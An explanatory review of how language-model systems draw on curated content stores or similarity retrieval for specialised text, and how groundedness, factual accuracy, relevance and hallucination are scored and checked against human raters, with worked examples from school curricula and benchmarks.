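# Curated content stores and similarity-based retrieval: the evidence on hallucination and relevance in specialised text from language models

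## Two ways to give a language model its source material

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing plausibly. Teachers use these models to draft lesson plans, doctors to get answers about treatment, and lawyers to look for precedents. Any dose the model gives must match the current guideline, and a Year 4 lesson must suit eight- and nine-year-olds and build on what they did in Year 3. Developers therefore rarely have a model write only from what it retained in training. Their software first fetches source material and puts it in the prompt, the text the model receives before it starts to write. This is usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

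One common method, similarity retrieval, searches a body of documents for the passages closest in meaning to the request. Another draws on a curated store of content that experts in the field have selected, checked and labelled, often with links to a curriculum, a clinical guideline or a legal code. The two are compatible, because curation concerns the quality of the content and similarity concerns how the software selects from it, and many systems use both.

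### Why models state false things

The word "hallucination" covers two kinds of error. A model may state something false as fact, or it may state something that its source material does not support, even if it is true. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, give the example of a model that names the right author of *Pride and Prejudice* and then adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, a date that is not in the reference text. Researchers score the two errors separately. Factual accuracy is the share of an output's claims that are true, and groundedness is the share that the supplied source supports.

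*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces false statements to how developers train and test models. A model first learns the statistical patterns of its training text, but some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the mathematics suggests that the model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong at this stage, even if every training document is accurate. Later training could teach it to admit ignorance, but most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that guesses outscores one that abstains. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

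Putting source material in the prompt lets a language model read the information instead of recalling it. The model can also use documents that were never in its training data, such as an organisation's internal files, and a reader can check the answer against the passages behind it, as Weber (2026) notes in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*. But models can still make mistakes about text in the prompt. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in the word "DEEPSEEK", answering "two" or "three", even though the prompt contained the word. Counting letters is unusually hard for these models because they process text in fragments of several letters. And if the retrieved passage is wrong or irrelevant, a model that follows it closely will be wrong too.

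### Similarity retrieval, step by step

To prepare the documents, software extracts the plain text from PDFs, web pages or slides and cuts it into chunks, often a few hundred words long. Chunking is needed because prompts have limited room and because embedding models, which turn text into numbers, can process only a limited amount at once. Amin (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, split 5,210 "risk factors" sections from American companies' annual reports into 508,714 chunks. The sections averaged 116,779 characters, and the embedding model could process at most 256 word fragments at a time. Neighbouring chunks usually overlap a little so that a passage crossing a boundary appears whole in at least one of them. Kovalskii, Belov and colleagues (2026), in *DCD*, set the overlap at 5% of a chunk, or 10% for repetitive documents.

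An embedding model then converts each chunk into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, or vector, made so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Yousuf, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Utilizing Metadata for Better Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used two embedding models that produce lists of 1,536 and 1,024 numbers. A vector database stores each embedding with its chunk, so that all the chunks are ready to search before anyone asks a question.

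When a request arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector *q*. The database compares *q* with the vector *d* of each chunk, usually by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}=\frac{q_1d_1+q_2d_2+\dots+q_nd_n}{\sqrt{q_1^2+\dots+q_n^2}\;\sqrt{d_1^2+\dots+d_n^2}}$$

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the vectors' lengths, so only their directions count. A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. With hundreds of thousands of chunks, an index usually finds the nearest vectors without making every comparison, but it occasionally misses one.

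The system puts the *k* highest-scoring chunks (Amin used eight) into the prompt, along with the request and an instruction to answer from the chunks. Weber points out that in this basic form, the language model writes the answer but plays no part in choosing the chunks. In agentic retrieval, the model also decides what to search for, which tool to use, and when to stop.

Many systems add keyword search, which ranks documents by the words they share with the query, usually with a formula called BM25. It suits exact names, codes and technical terms. Some also add a reranker, a slower model that reads the query and each candidate passage together and reorders the candidates. Kovalskii and colleagues tested a version that reranked the top 20 chunks and passed the best ten to the language model. A reranker can only reorder what the earlier search found, so in this version the right chunk would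 not reach the language model if the search ranked it 21st.

### What goes into a curated store

Subject experts choose, check and label the material in a curated store. A clinical store might label each passage with its guideline section and date of issue, and a teaching store might use subject, year and topic. The Department for Education's *AIECS Public Serving API* (2026) has given software developers in England such a store since February 2026, with content already processed for use with AI. The department's *Licensing* page lists material from the department itself, the schools inspectorate Ofsted, the Standards and Testing Agency, the Education Endowment Foundation and Oak National Academy, a publicly funded body that makes free lessons. The store is still in public beta, and five organisations are taking part in the department's *Advanced Support Programme* (2026), which runs until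 December 2026 and gathers evidence on how the store can best help developers.

Labels can go well beyond subject and year. The Oak National Academy's *Oak Curriculum Ontology* (2026) formally defines the kinds of thing in Oak's curriculum and the links they can have. A lesson has key learning points, keywords, and common misconceptions with their corrections. A unit (a group of lessons) includes the prior knowledge it requires and the reason pupils meet it at that point. A separate field gives each lesson's position in the sequence. A 300-word chunk cut from the middle of a worksheet would contain very little of this information.

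With labels in place, software can reach the content without comparing meanings at all. The Oak National Academy's *Oak Curriculum MCP*, a service that connects AI assistants to Oak's lessons, offers several routes:

- **By key.** The identifier "unit:comparing-fractions" returns that unit and no other.
- **By filter.** A request for lessons on the Romans for Year 3 becomes a search for "Romans" with the year set to 3.
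- **By link.** Starting from a named unit, the service follows prerequisite links backwards, two levels by default and three at most. Two levels typically bring back about four units.

Lookup by key also makes failures easier to detect. If a unit identifier does not exist, Oak's prerequisite tool reports it as unknown, whereas a plain top-*k* search always returns *k* chunks, however poor the best match is.

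*Academic standards alignment* by Learning Commons, which publishes curriculum data for education software, shows the same idea with American school standards. Each state can word and number its standards differently, so a prompt for "a 3rd grade fractions lesson" doesn't specify which version the model should use. Given a standard's code and the name of the state, Learning Commons returns the official wording, the skills that make up the standard and its place in the order of learning. Someone has to build all of this data, and so far the order of learning exists only for mathematics, although the wording covers all 50 states.

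### Codification and knowledge graphs

Much expert knowledge sits in prose that no program can look up. England's national curriculum is a case in point. Roberts (2026), in *How AI gets lesson planning wrong*, observes that it exists as PDFs and prose documents, from which a model can extract some meaning but not enough to know what a Year 8 science class should already understand. (Roberts is Oak's interim chief executive and is recommending Oak's own remedy.)

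Codification means rewriting such prose as structured records. The technology company Faculty did this for part of the curriculum in a project for the Department for Education, and Faculty's *Use Cases for Generative AI in Education* (2024) describes the format. Each record contains the type of error a pupil might make, a subtype, the school year in which pupils should learn the point, a short description, and examples of correct and incorrect use. The record for contractions is labelled "spelling" and Year 2. It lists "can't", "it's" and four other correct forms, and gives a sentence containing "willn't" with its correction. A program can then retrieve every Year 2 spelling requirement and nothing else. The work is slow, and Faculty covered only a selection of grammar, punctuation and spelling requirements for Years 1 to 4.

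Official bodies have begun to do this work. The department promised to supply the National Curriculum and several other frameworks in codified form, in answers to bidders on the procurement site Contracts Finder (2024). England's next curriculum, which schools will teach from September 2028, will be machine-readable from the outset, according to the government announcement *new curriculum to give young people the skills for life and work*.

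A knowledge graph stores the links between items as well as the items. Roberts gives the example of a pupil who struggles with Pythagoras' theorem. An experienced teacher knows that the trouble may be with an earlier topic, such as angles or the properties of triangles. A graph records that knowledge as named links from the theorem to the earlier topics, which a program can follow. By June 2026 Oak had mapped six subjects this way.

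Who or what draws the links matters a good deal. In an expert-built graph, the links rest on decisions by people who know the field, though not always on a separate decision for each link. Oak National Academy derives its prerequisite links from the order in which experts have placed units in a "thread", a strand of related ideas that runs across the school years. According to Oak's documentation, the order of units within a single year has no meaning. Experts can also test a finished graph. *An Ontology for Representing Curriculum and Learning Material* (2025) checked its curriculum graph against questions that educators and subject specialists had supplied.

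In most research under the name GraphRAG, by contrast, a language model builds the graph. It lists the people, concepts and events in the documents and the relations between them. This saves a great deal of expert time, and it works for document collections that no expert will go through. But each link is as open to hallucination as any other text the model writes.

Amin took a third route, using a program to build the graph from the structured forms that companies and their directors file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Every link includes the number of the filing it came from. The forms also give each director a permanent identifier. Three people in the data share the surname of one person in the test questions, and only the identifier distinguishes them. The graph has fewer links where the forms have no identifier. Amin had to rely on names to match subsidiaries to companies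 that file their own reports, and this produced 246 links for 200,869 subsidiaries.

### A worked example

Suppose a teacher asks for a Year 4 lesson on fractions, and the store holds two lessons on the topic, both accurate and well made. Real embeddings have a thousand numbers or more, but two are enough to show the problem. Let the query be (1, 0), the Year 6 lesson (0.96, 0.28) and the Year 4 lesson (0.8, 0.6). All three vectors have length 1, so the bottom line of the cosine formula is 1 and only the top line needs working out:

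- Year 6 lesson: 1 × 0.96 + 0 × 0.28 = 0.96
- Year 4 lesson: 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.80

Similarity retrieval ranks the Year 6 lesson first, and with *k* = 1 only that lesson enters the prompt. The model may then write a clear, perfectly grounded lesson plan, with every statement agreeing with the source, but the class will still get content meant for children two years older. Improving the content would not help, since nothing was wrong with it.

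A filter on the year label removes the Year 6 lesson before the comparison starts. The Year 4 lesson still scores 0.80, but it is now the only candidate. *Scaling Retrieval Augmented Generation with RAG Fusion* (2026) uses filters on product category in the same way, to narrow what the system can search without changing the scoring.

The numbers here are invented, but the situation is common among similar documents. Two companies' paragraphs about supply-chain disruption lie close together in embedding space, and Amin argues that the company a passage belongs to is not part of its meaning. Similarly, a page on comparing fractions may never mention the year it was written for.

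A developer could instead write the label into the chunk before embedding it, so that the label shifts the vector. Yousuf and colleagues tried this with 120 questions about technology companies' annual reports. They put a short header with the company, year and section in front of each chunk. With OpenAI's embedding model and plain chunks, the top five results included a passage that supported the answer for about a third of the questions. The header raised that to 55% for general questions and 65% for more detailed ones. Embedding the labels separately and adding the two vectors together did about as well, at 63% and 60%. (A language model wrote the reference answers and picked the supporting passages, so the exact figures depend on its choices.)

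These gains are large, but a label inside an embedding only influences the ranking. Even with the labels, none of the five retrieved chunks came from the right company's report for the right year in 7% to 17% of the questions. Filtering by company and year would have excluded every other report.

Filters can exclude the right material. The system has to identify "Year 4" in the request to set the filter, and if it misreads the request, the right lesson is left out of the results entirely instead of ranked lower. Kovalskii and colleagues, whose system has a language model choose a subject area before the vector search begins, warn that a mistake at that point confines the search to the wrong part of the collection. A correct filter can also be too narrow. A Year 4 class that never grasped Year 3 fractions needs the earlier material, which a year filter excludes but a prerequisite link would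 find.

### Content and selection as separate choices

The worked example kept the content the same and changed only how it was selected. Any system can be classified by whether experts have vetted its content and whether its software selects that content by similarity or by labels, keys and links.

| | Selection by similarity | Selection by structure |
|---|---|---|
| **Curated content** | Search by meaning over lessons that experts have checked, as in Oak's lesson-planning assistant Aila | A lesson fetched by its identifier, a school standard by its code, a unit's prerequisites by their links |
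| **Content not curated** | Standard RAG over an organisation's manuals, reports and case files | Filters or graph links over documents that no expert has vetted, such as Amin's graph of company filings |

Keyword search goes in the left-hand column for this purpose, because it too ranks passages by their text and not by their labels.

Many systems belong in the top left cell, where content is both curated and retrieved. Oak National Academy offers lookup by identifier and by link, but when a teacher types a topic, it searches the same expert-made lessons by keyword and similarity combined. Search engines for a single field have long applied ordinary ranking to a restricted collection, as Google does for patents and academic papers. *Domain-specific Information Retrieval* (Verberne, Piroi and Hanbury, 2026) reports that this kind of restriction has served as a simple definition of domain-specific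 search. Restricting the collection is often not enough for professionals. Surveys of legal researchers, recruiters, patent searchers and healthcare information specialists found that they prefer Boolean queries, which state exactly which terms a document must or must not contain, and have mixed feelings about relevance ranking.

In practice, the two approaches can overlap. A single Oak search can filter by year and then rank the remaining results by similarity, which combines both. Curation also varies in degree. A company's filings follow legal rules about what they must contain, but no expert has picked out the good ones.

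The table is most useful for interpreting comparisons. A team that replaces similarity retrieval over a folder of PDFs with lookups in a codified curriculum moves from the bottom left cell to the top right, which changes both the content and the selection method. If its lesson plans improve, the cause may be the cleaner content, the more exact selection or both. To find out which, the team would also have to run similarity retrieval over the codified records, or add year labels to the original PDFs and filter on those.

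## How groundedness and relevance are scored

A team comparing these systems could score their lesson plans by counting the claims that the source material supports, the claims that are true, or the claims that suit the class. These counts often differ, and a change that improves one may leave another unchanged.

### Three scores for one fact sheet

Suppose a teacher asks for a Year 4 fact sheet on solids, liquids and gases, and the software puts a single textbook page in the prompt. The resulting fact sheet makes ten claims:

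| Claims | Does the page support them? | Are they true? |
|---|---|---|
| Seven facts from the page, four of them about how particles move | Yes | Yes |
| "Water boils at 90 °C", copied from a misprint on the page | Yes | No |
| "Mercury is liquid at room temperature", which the page does not mention | No | Yes |
| "Condensation turns a liquid into a gas", which the page does not mention | No | No |

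$$\text{groundedness}=\frac{\text{claims the source supports}}{\text{all claims}}=\frac{7+1}{10}\qquad\text{factual accuracy}=\frac{\text{true claims}}{\text{all claims}}=\frac{7+1}{10}$$

Groundedness and accuracy are both 8/10, but not for the same claims. The misprinted boiling point is grounded but inaccurate, while the sentence about mercury is accurate but not grounded. If an expert corrects the misprint and the model copies the corrected figure, accuracy rises to 9/10 and groundedness stays at 8/10. A team that measured only groundedness would see no benefit from the correction.

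Relevance is how far a text addresses what the user asked for. All ten claims are about solids, liquids and gases, so the fact sheet is on topic. Curriculum alignment is a stricter kind of relevance that measures whether the content matches a syllabus, including the year and order in which it is taught. England's curriculum leaves the particle model to secondary school, so the four claims about particles come too early and alignment is 6/10. All four are true and well supported, but without them only three of the ten claims are grounded, true and suitable for the class. A reader couldn't work this out from the three scores alone.

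Published "hallucination rates" do not always separate these failures. Alansari and Luqman call additions like the 1797 date for *Pride and Prejudice* extrinsic hallucinations, and contradictions of the source, such as naming Charles Dickens as the novel's author, intrinsic ones. Both lower groundedness by the same amount, although a contradiction is usually the worse error. Their survey also counts ignoring an instruction as a hallucination, such as when a user asks for a translation and gets a new sentence about the same subject. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026) includes true but irrelevant content, such as accurate facts about solar flares in an article on climate policy. Most people would call ignored instructions and irrelevant content failures of relevance.

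### Checking claims one at a time

Many current methods follow the pattern of FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues published in 2023 and tried out on biographies. It has four steps:

1. A language model breaks each answer into short statements with one fact apiece. "Water freezes at 0 °C and boils at 100 °C" becomes two statements.
2. Software searches a reference collection, originally Wikipedia, for passages about each statement.
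3. A language model decides whether those passages support the statement.
4. The software works out the supported share for each answer and averages it over all the answers.

If *R* is the set of answers, leaving out refusals, and *A*<sub>y</sub> is the set of statements in answer *y*, then:

$$\text{FActScore}=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{y\in R}\frac{\text{supported statements in }A_y}{|A_y|}$$

RAGAS, a toolkit that Shahul Es and colleagues introduced in the same year, does almost the same sum with a different reference. Its faithfulness score compares the statements only with the passages that the system retrieved:

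$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{\text{statements that the retrieved passages support}}{\text{all statements in the answer}}$$

FActScore approximates factual accuracy by checking claims against Wikipedia, whereas RAGAS measures groundedness by checking them against the retrieved passages. The sentence about mercury would probably pass under FActScore and fail under RAGAS.

Both scores depend on how the model splits the text. If it combined the fact sheet's two unsupported claims into one statement, groundedness would rise from 8/10 to 8/9 without any change to the fact sheet.

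Researchers still use this procedure in 2026, with newer models in each role. Haque and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, extract the claims from its own answers and check them against web pages. Their system also withholds an answer if its support score stays below a threshold, such as 70, after every search. This protects users, but the remaining answers have high groundedness partly because the system has withheld the poorly supported ones.

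Checking every statement with a large model is slow and expensive. An entailment model is a smaller program that does only step 3. Given a passage and a sentence, it estimates the probability that the passage implies the sentence. MiniCheck, which Tang, Laban and Durrett published in 2024, learned the task from synthetic examples written by GPT-4 and matched GPT-4's performance at about a four-hundredth of the cost. Long documents do not fit into such a model at once, so the software cuts the document into pieces *D*<sub>1</sub>, *D*<sub>2</sub> and so on, and keeps the highest probability for each claim *c*:

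$$\text{support}(c)=\max_j\;p(D_j\text{ implies }c)$$

This works if one piece contains all the evidence. But if the boiling point of water is in one piece and that of alcohol is in another, neither piece alone implies that alcohol boils at a lower temperature, and the model may reject the claim even though the two together support it.

Lawyers and doctors often check a claim through its citation, so a fact that is somewhere in the source but has the wrong citation is of little use to them. ALCE, a benchmark by Tianyu Gao and colleagues (2023), uses an entailment model to score the citations themselves:

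$$\text{citation recall}=\frac{\text{statements that their cited passages support}}{\text{all statements}}$$

$$\text{citation precision}=\frac{\text{citations that help to support their statement}}{\text{all citations}}$$

A citation is unhelpful if its passage does not support the statement by itself and the other cited passages support the statement just as well without that citation. Suppose a sentence on boiling points cites pages 12 and 40, and page 12 proves it but page 40 does not. Recall for that sentence is 1 and precision is 1/2. If the sentence cited only page 40, both would be 0, even though the source as a whole supports it.

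### Scoring the search separately

If an answer is poor, the search may have missed the right passage or the model may have misused it. Retrieval measures isolate the search. They usually need a list of the passages that are relevant to each query, which people or a language model must draw up. For the top *k* results:

$$\text{recall at }k=\frac{\text{relevant passages in the top }k}{\text{all relevant passages}}\qquad\text{precision at }k=\frac{\text{relevant passages in the top }k}{k}$$

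If the collection holds four relevant chunks and the top eight results include three of them, recall at 8 is 3/4 and precision at 8 is 3/8. When one good passage is enough, researchers often use the hit rate, the share of queries with at least one relevant passage in the top *k*. Yousuf and colleagues measured the hit rate in their test of headers on annual reports.

Other measures give more credit for relevant passages near the top of the list. Reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant passage, so third place scores 1/3. Retriever benchmarks more often use normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), where *rel*<sub>i</sub> is the relevance grade of the passage in position *i*:

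$$\text{DCG at }k=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{rel_i}{\log_2(i+1)}\qquad\text{nDCG at }k=\frac{\text{DCG at }k}{\text{DCG at }k\text{ of the best possible order}}$$

If only one passage is relevant, nDCG is 1 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes third.

RAGAS also has a measure, context relevance, that needs no list. A language model picks out the retrieved sentences that are necessary for answering the question, and the score is their share of all the retrieved sentences. Unnecessary text lowers the score, but the measure can mislead. A search that returns only one necessary sentence and misses nine others scores 100%. Fetching a whole lesson by its identifier scores badly if the teacher needed only one paragraph, even though the software found the right lesson.

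### Grading the whole answer

FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google, gives no partial credit. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,719 requests, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens (word fragments) and an instruction to use only that document. Language models judge the answers. One of the judging prompts tells the model to label each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory or not needing support (such as "Enjoy your fruit!"), and to quote the evidence. An answer passes only if the document supports every claim that needs support, so the Year 4 fact sheet would fail, as would a fact sheet with one claim that is true but unsupported.

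Longer answers are less likely to pass. If each claim has a 98% chance of being supported, independently of the others, an answer with ten claims passes with probability 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 82%. With thirty claims, the probability is about 55%. A model can therefore have a pass rate near 70% even when well over 90% of its claims are grounded.

Scores also depend on the judges. For the second version, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) kept the requests but changed the judges to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and revised their instructions. It averages the results of two judges from different companies because models tend to rate their own writing higher. The highest score that LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* lists for the original version is 87.8%, for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2% on the second version. The preview may have differed somewhat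 from the later model, but most of the drop probably comes from stricter grading, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

The software company Vectara grades whole summaries with its own detection model, which scores each one from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Vectara replaced its original 1,000 articles with more than 7,700 longer and harder ones because the best models had bunched together at the top of its leaderboard. The new collection includes medical, legal and technical texts, and hallucination rates on it are much higher. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, a 2025 paper from the company, presents the older leaderboard alongside Vectara's FaithJudge, a language model that is given examples of hallucinations marked by people before it grades a new answer. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* lists FaithJudge results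 for selected models.

| Benchmark | Best result | Some other results |
|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding, second version (December 2025), share of answers that pass | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 74.2% | Gemini 2.5 Flash 69.9%, GPT-5 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0%, Claude 4.5 Opus 62.1% |
| Vectara's new leaderboard (late 2025), share of summaries hallucinated | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 3.3% | Gemini 3 Pro 13.6%; GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both above 10% |
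| FaithJudge (2025), hallucination rate | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 6.26% | Gemini 2.5 Pro 6.65%, GPT-4.1 11.94%, GPT-4o 15.85% |

These results are about a year old, and developers have since released stronger models. The results still show that groundedness and factual accuracy don't always go together in practice. In a separate test by Cheng and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro answered 76.4% of factual questions correctly from memory, against 63.2% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, the older model scored about five points higher on keeping to a document.

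The FACTS scores are only a partial guide for specialised text. The benchmark supplies the right document with every request, so it does not test retrieval, and it excludes requests that need expert knowledge of a field.

Some studies instead have a judge read two answers and pick the better one. The win rate is the share of comparisons that a system wins. It doesn't measure whether either answer is accurate, and ties can make it hard to interpret. On one set of 150 questions, Haque and colleagues' retrieval system won 75 comparisons against the same model without retrieval, lost 30 and tied 45. Its win rate was therefore 50%, which could be mistaken for an even result.

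### Refusals and short answers

A system can raise its groundedness score by writing less. If the fact sheet stopped after three well-supported sentences, it would score 3/3. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the key advantages and disadvantages of wind energy according to a detailed report. An answer that wind energy is renewable and clean "but it has some challenges too" is fully grounded and almost useless. FACTS Grounding therefore has its judges check whether each answer addresses the request, and answers that don't are counted as failures. In the benchmark's original version, this check lowered scores by 1% to 5%, enough to move Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second.

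An outright refusal makes no claims at all, so its groundedness is 0/0. Haque and colleagues entered refusals as zeros, with odd results. On FreshQA, a set of questions about current events, their system gave 116 denials (answers that reject the question's premise or report no answer) and 34 factual answers. The factual answers had a groundedness of 84.5% and a hallucination rate of 15.5%. Averaged over all 150 questions, the figures became:

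$$\frac{34\times84.5+116\times0}{150}\approx19.2\qquad\frac{34\times15.5+116\times0}{150}\approx3.5$$

The same system thus appears to be very poorly grounded but to hallucinate hardly at all. Haque and colleagues also give figures for the 34 answers alone, which are much easier to interpret. But these figures leave out the denials, so they don't show how many of the denials were necessary. Haque and colleagues call all 116 correct, although they report that only 39% of the questions, about 58, have a false or unresolved premise.

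Vectara leaves refusals out of its hallucination rate and publishes an answer rate beside it. Its list of the top 25 models includes only those that summarised at least 95% of the articles. Vectara also reports the average length of the summaries.

For questions with one short answer, Cheng and colleagues use three linked measures:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{\text{correct}}{\text{all questions}}\qquad\text{attempted accuracy}=\frac{\text{correct}}{\text{questions attempted}}\qquad\text{hedging rate}=\frac{\text{not attempted}}{\text{all questions}}$$

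In the test with a web search tool, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Pro were almost equally accurate on the questions they attempted (87.5% and 87.6%). But GPT-5 mini did not attempt 22.5% of the questions, against 4.4% for Gemini 3 Pro, so it answered fewer correctly overall (67.9% against 83.8%). Which model is better depends on the use. A doctor, for example, may prefer the model that declines more often if the alternative is a wrong dose.

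Individual scores also vary more when answers are short. One unsupported claim in three lowers groundedness to 67%, while one in twenty lowers it only to 95%. Haque and colleagues report groundedness of just 66.9% on a set of 50 questions about global statistics, where answers contained two or three claims. The better of their explanations is that the retrieved source and the answer often used different units or figures from different years. They also cite the small number of claims per answer, but that explanation is incomplete because variation in both directions should largely cancel out in an average, so a lower average means that more claims failed.

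One remedy is to combine groundedness with a target length. F1@K, which Jerry Wei and colleagues proposed in 2024, sets a number *K* of supported facts that a reader would want. With *S* supported and *N* unsupported facts in the answer:

$$P=\frac{S}{S+N}\qquad R=\min\left(\frac{S}{K},1\right)\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

With *K* = 10, the full fact sheet scores 0.80 and the three-sentence version only 0.46, despite its perfect groundedness. However, any supported fact counts towards the target, even one the reader has no use for.

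Nugget scoring looks for particular content. The idea goes back to the question-answering tests of the early 2000s at TREC, a series of evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. TREC's RAG track, which began in 2024, revived it with language models doing part of the work. Human assessors or a model list the facts, or nuggets, that a good answer should contain, and mark each as "vital" or "okay". A judge then decides whether the answer contains each nugget fully, partly or not at all:

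$$\text{strict vital score}=\frac{\text{vital nuggets fully present}}{\text{all vital nuggets}}$$

If a Year 4 fact sheet has five vital nuggets and an answer covers three fully and one partly, its strict score is 3/5. A more lenient version gives half a mark for partial coverage, so the score is 3.5/5. A refusal scores 0. Nugget scores have the opposite weakness to groundedness scores, because a long answer covers more nuggets and false additions don't lower the score. The 2024 track limited answers to 400 words and scored citation support separately.

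Cheng and colleagues combine groundedness and relevance in a single pass-or-fail score for answers to questions about images. To pass, an answer must cover the essential facts in a list written by people and must not contradict that list, the image or common knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Pro met the coverage requirement more often than GPT-5 (67.7% against 59.9%), but it also failed the contradiction requirement more often. Their overall pass rates were close, at 46.9% and 44.1%, so a developer choosing between them would learn more from the separate coverage and contradiction rates.

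### True, on topic and wrong for the class

RAGAS detects wandering answers by working backwards. A language model reads the answer and writes *n* questions that it would answer. An embedding model then compares each of these questions *q*<sub>i</sub> with the user's real question *q*:

$$\text{answer relevance}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(q,q_i)$$

If an article on climate policy drifts into solar flares, some of the questions generated from it would be about solar flares, which would lower its score. The Year 4 fact sheet would probably score well, because a question about particles in solids and liquids is similar to one about solids and liquids. The score uses the same cosine similarity that ranked a Year 6 fractions lesson above a Year 4 one, and it is no better at distinguishing school years.

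Catching this kind of error requires a rubric, which is a list of criteria, drawn from the syllabus. For the fact sheet, the criteria might be that the text includes evaporation and condensation and leaves out the particle model. Without the criterion about what to leave out, the four particle claims would not be caught. A human or a language model can check each criterion separately, so a teacher can see which one the text failed.

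Learning Commons publishes open evaluators that apply teaching rubrics of this general kind. Learning Commons' *Grade Level Appropriateness*, first released in September 2025 and last updated in August 2026, estimates which American school grades could read an informational text independently. It considers vocabulary, sentence structure, how openly the text states its purpose, and what pupils of that age already know. One ingredient is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, an old formula based on the length of words and sentences:

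$$\text{grade}=0.39\times\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}}+11.8\times\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}-15.59$$

A text with ten words per sentence and 1.4 syllables per word scores 4.8, roughly the end of Grade 4. A language model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, makes the other judgements using a rubric from the education organisation Student Achievement Partners. The evaluator returns a grade band with its reasons, and suggests another band in which students could read the text with help, such as a picture or vocabulary teaching beforehand. Learning Commons warns that other models or settings will give different results and may be less accurate. It also offers separate evaluators for vocabulary, the background knowledge a text requires and how directly the text conveys its meaning, and has published the expert-annotated texts behind them.

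These tools measure how hard a text is, which is only part of curriculum alignment. The grade-level evaluator receives only the text, so it cannot check whether the content belongs to a particular standard. A paragraph about particles in short, plain sentences might well pass as suitable for eight-year-olds. To catch the mismatch, a developer would have to give the evaluator the official requirements for that year as well as the text. The standards data from Learning Commons has no international coverage, so a developer in England would need a codified version of the National Curriculum.

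## How far automatic scores agree with human raters

Groundedness and relevance scores rest on thousands of small judgements, such as whether a page supports one sentence of an answer. A program usually makes them because people are slow and expensive. Researchers test the program on text that people have already labelled.

### Detecting unsupported claims

RAGTruth (Niu et al., 2024) contains 17,790 responses that six models wrote from supplied source material. Human labellers marked the exact words that the source did not support. They also recorded whether those words conflicted with the source or had no basis in it, and whether the error was evident or subtle (*Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, 2026). In the question-answering part, the share of responses with at least one marked passage ranged from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for the small Llama-2-7B. Errors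 are much more common in the part where models turn structured data into prose. A detector could therefore raise its score just by recognising the task, and *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends scoring each task separately.

FaithBench is smaller and deliberately harder. It has ten summaries of each of 75 articles, chosen because automatic detectors often disagreed on them. Annotators called an addition "benign" if it was true but absent from the article, and "unwanted" if it was contradictory or unsupported. Detectors reached only about 50% accuracy in *FaithBench* (2024). *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* later reported a balanced accuracy of 84.0% for Vectara's FaithJudge with OpenAI's o3-mini and 60.8% with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. These figures don't measure how well the detectors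 do on ordinary summaries, because the easy cases are missing.

The broadest test is LLM-AggreFact. Tang, Laban and Durrett combined ten human-labelled collections for it in *MiniCheck* (2024), and it now has eleven, including RAGTruth, with 29,320 test claims. Its leaderboard uses balanced accuracy:

$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{supported claims accepted}}{\text{all supported claims}}+\frac{\text{unsupported claims caught}}{\text{all unsupported claims}}\right)$$

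Plain accuracy would be misleading here. In one collection of news summaries, the source supports 501 of the 558 claims, so a checker that approved every claim would be 90% accurate, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing.

Progress on this test has been slow. *HalluGuard* (2025) lists 77.4% for a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck and 75.9% for GPT-4o. In November 2026, Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, reported 79.5% for a system that puts questions about each claim to as many as three models and accepts a contradiction only when two agree. That is level with the best system on the leaderboard. (Their company sells GauntletScore, but they have released its verdicts so that others can check the score.) The average hides large differences:

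| Collection | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFQA (long answers to questions) | 89.9% | 88.7% | 89.3% |
| RAGTruth | 84.9% | 90.8% | 87.8% |
| AggreFact-CNN (news summaries) | 95.0% | 57.9% | 76.5% |
| ExpertQA (questions from experts) | 60.5% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Average of all eleven | 81.9% | 77.2% | 79.5% |

ExpertQA is probably the closest of these to specialised text, and the leading checkers all score about 60% on it.

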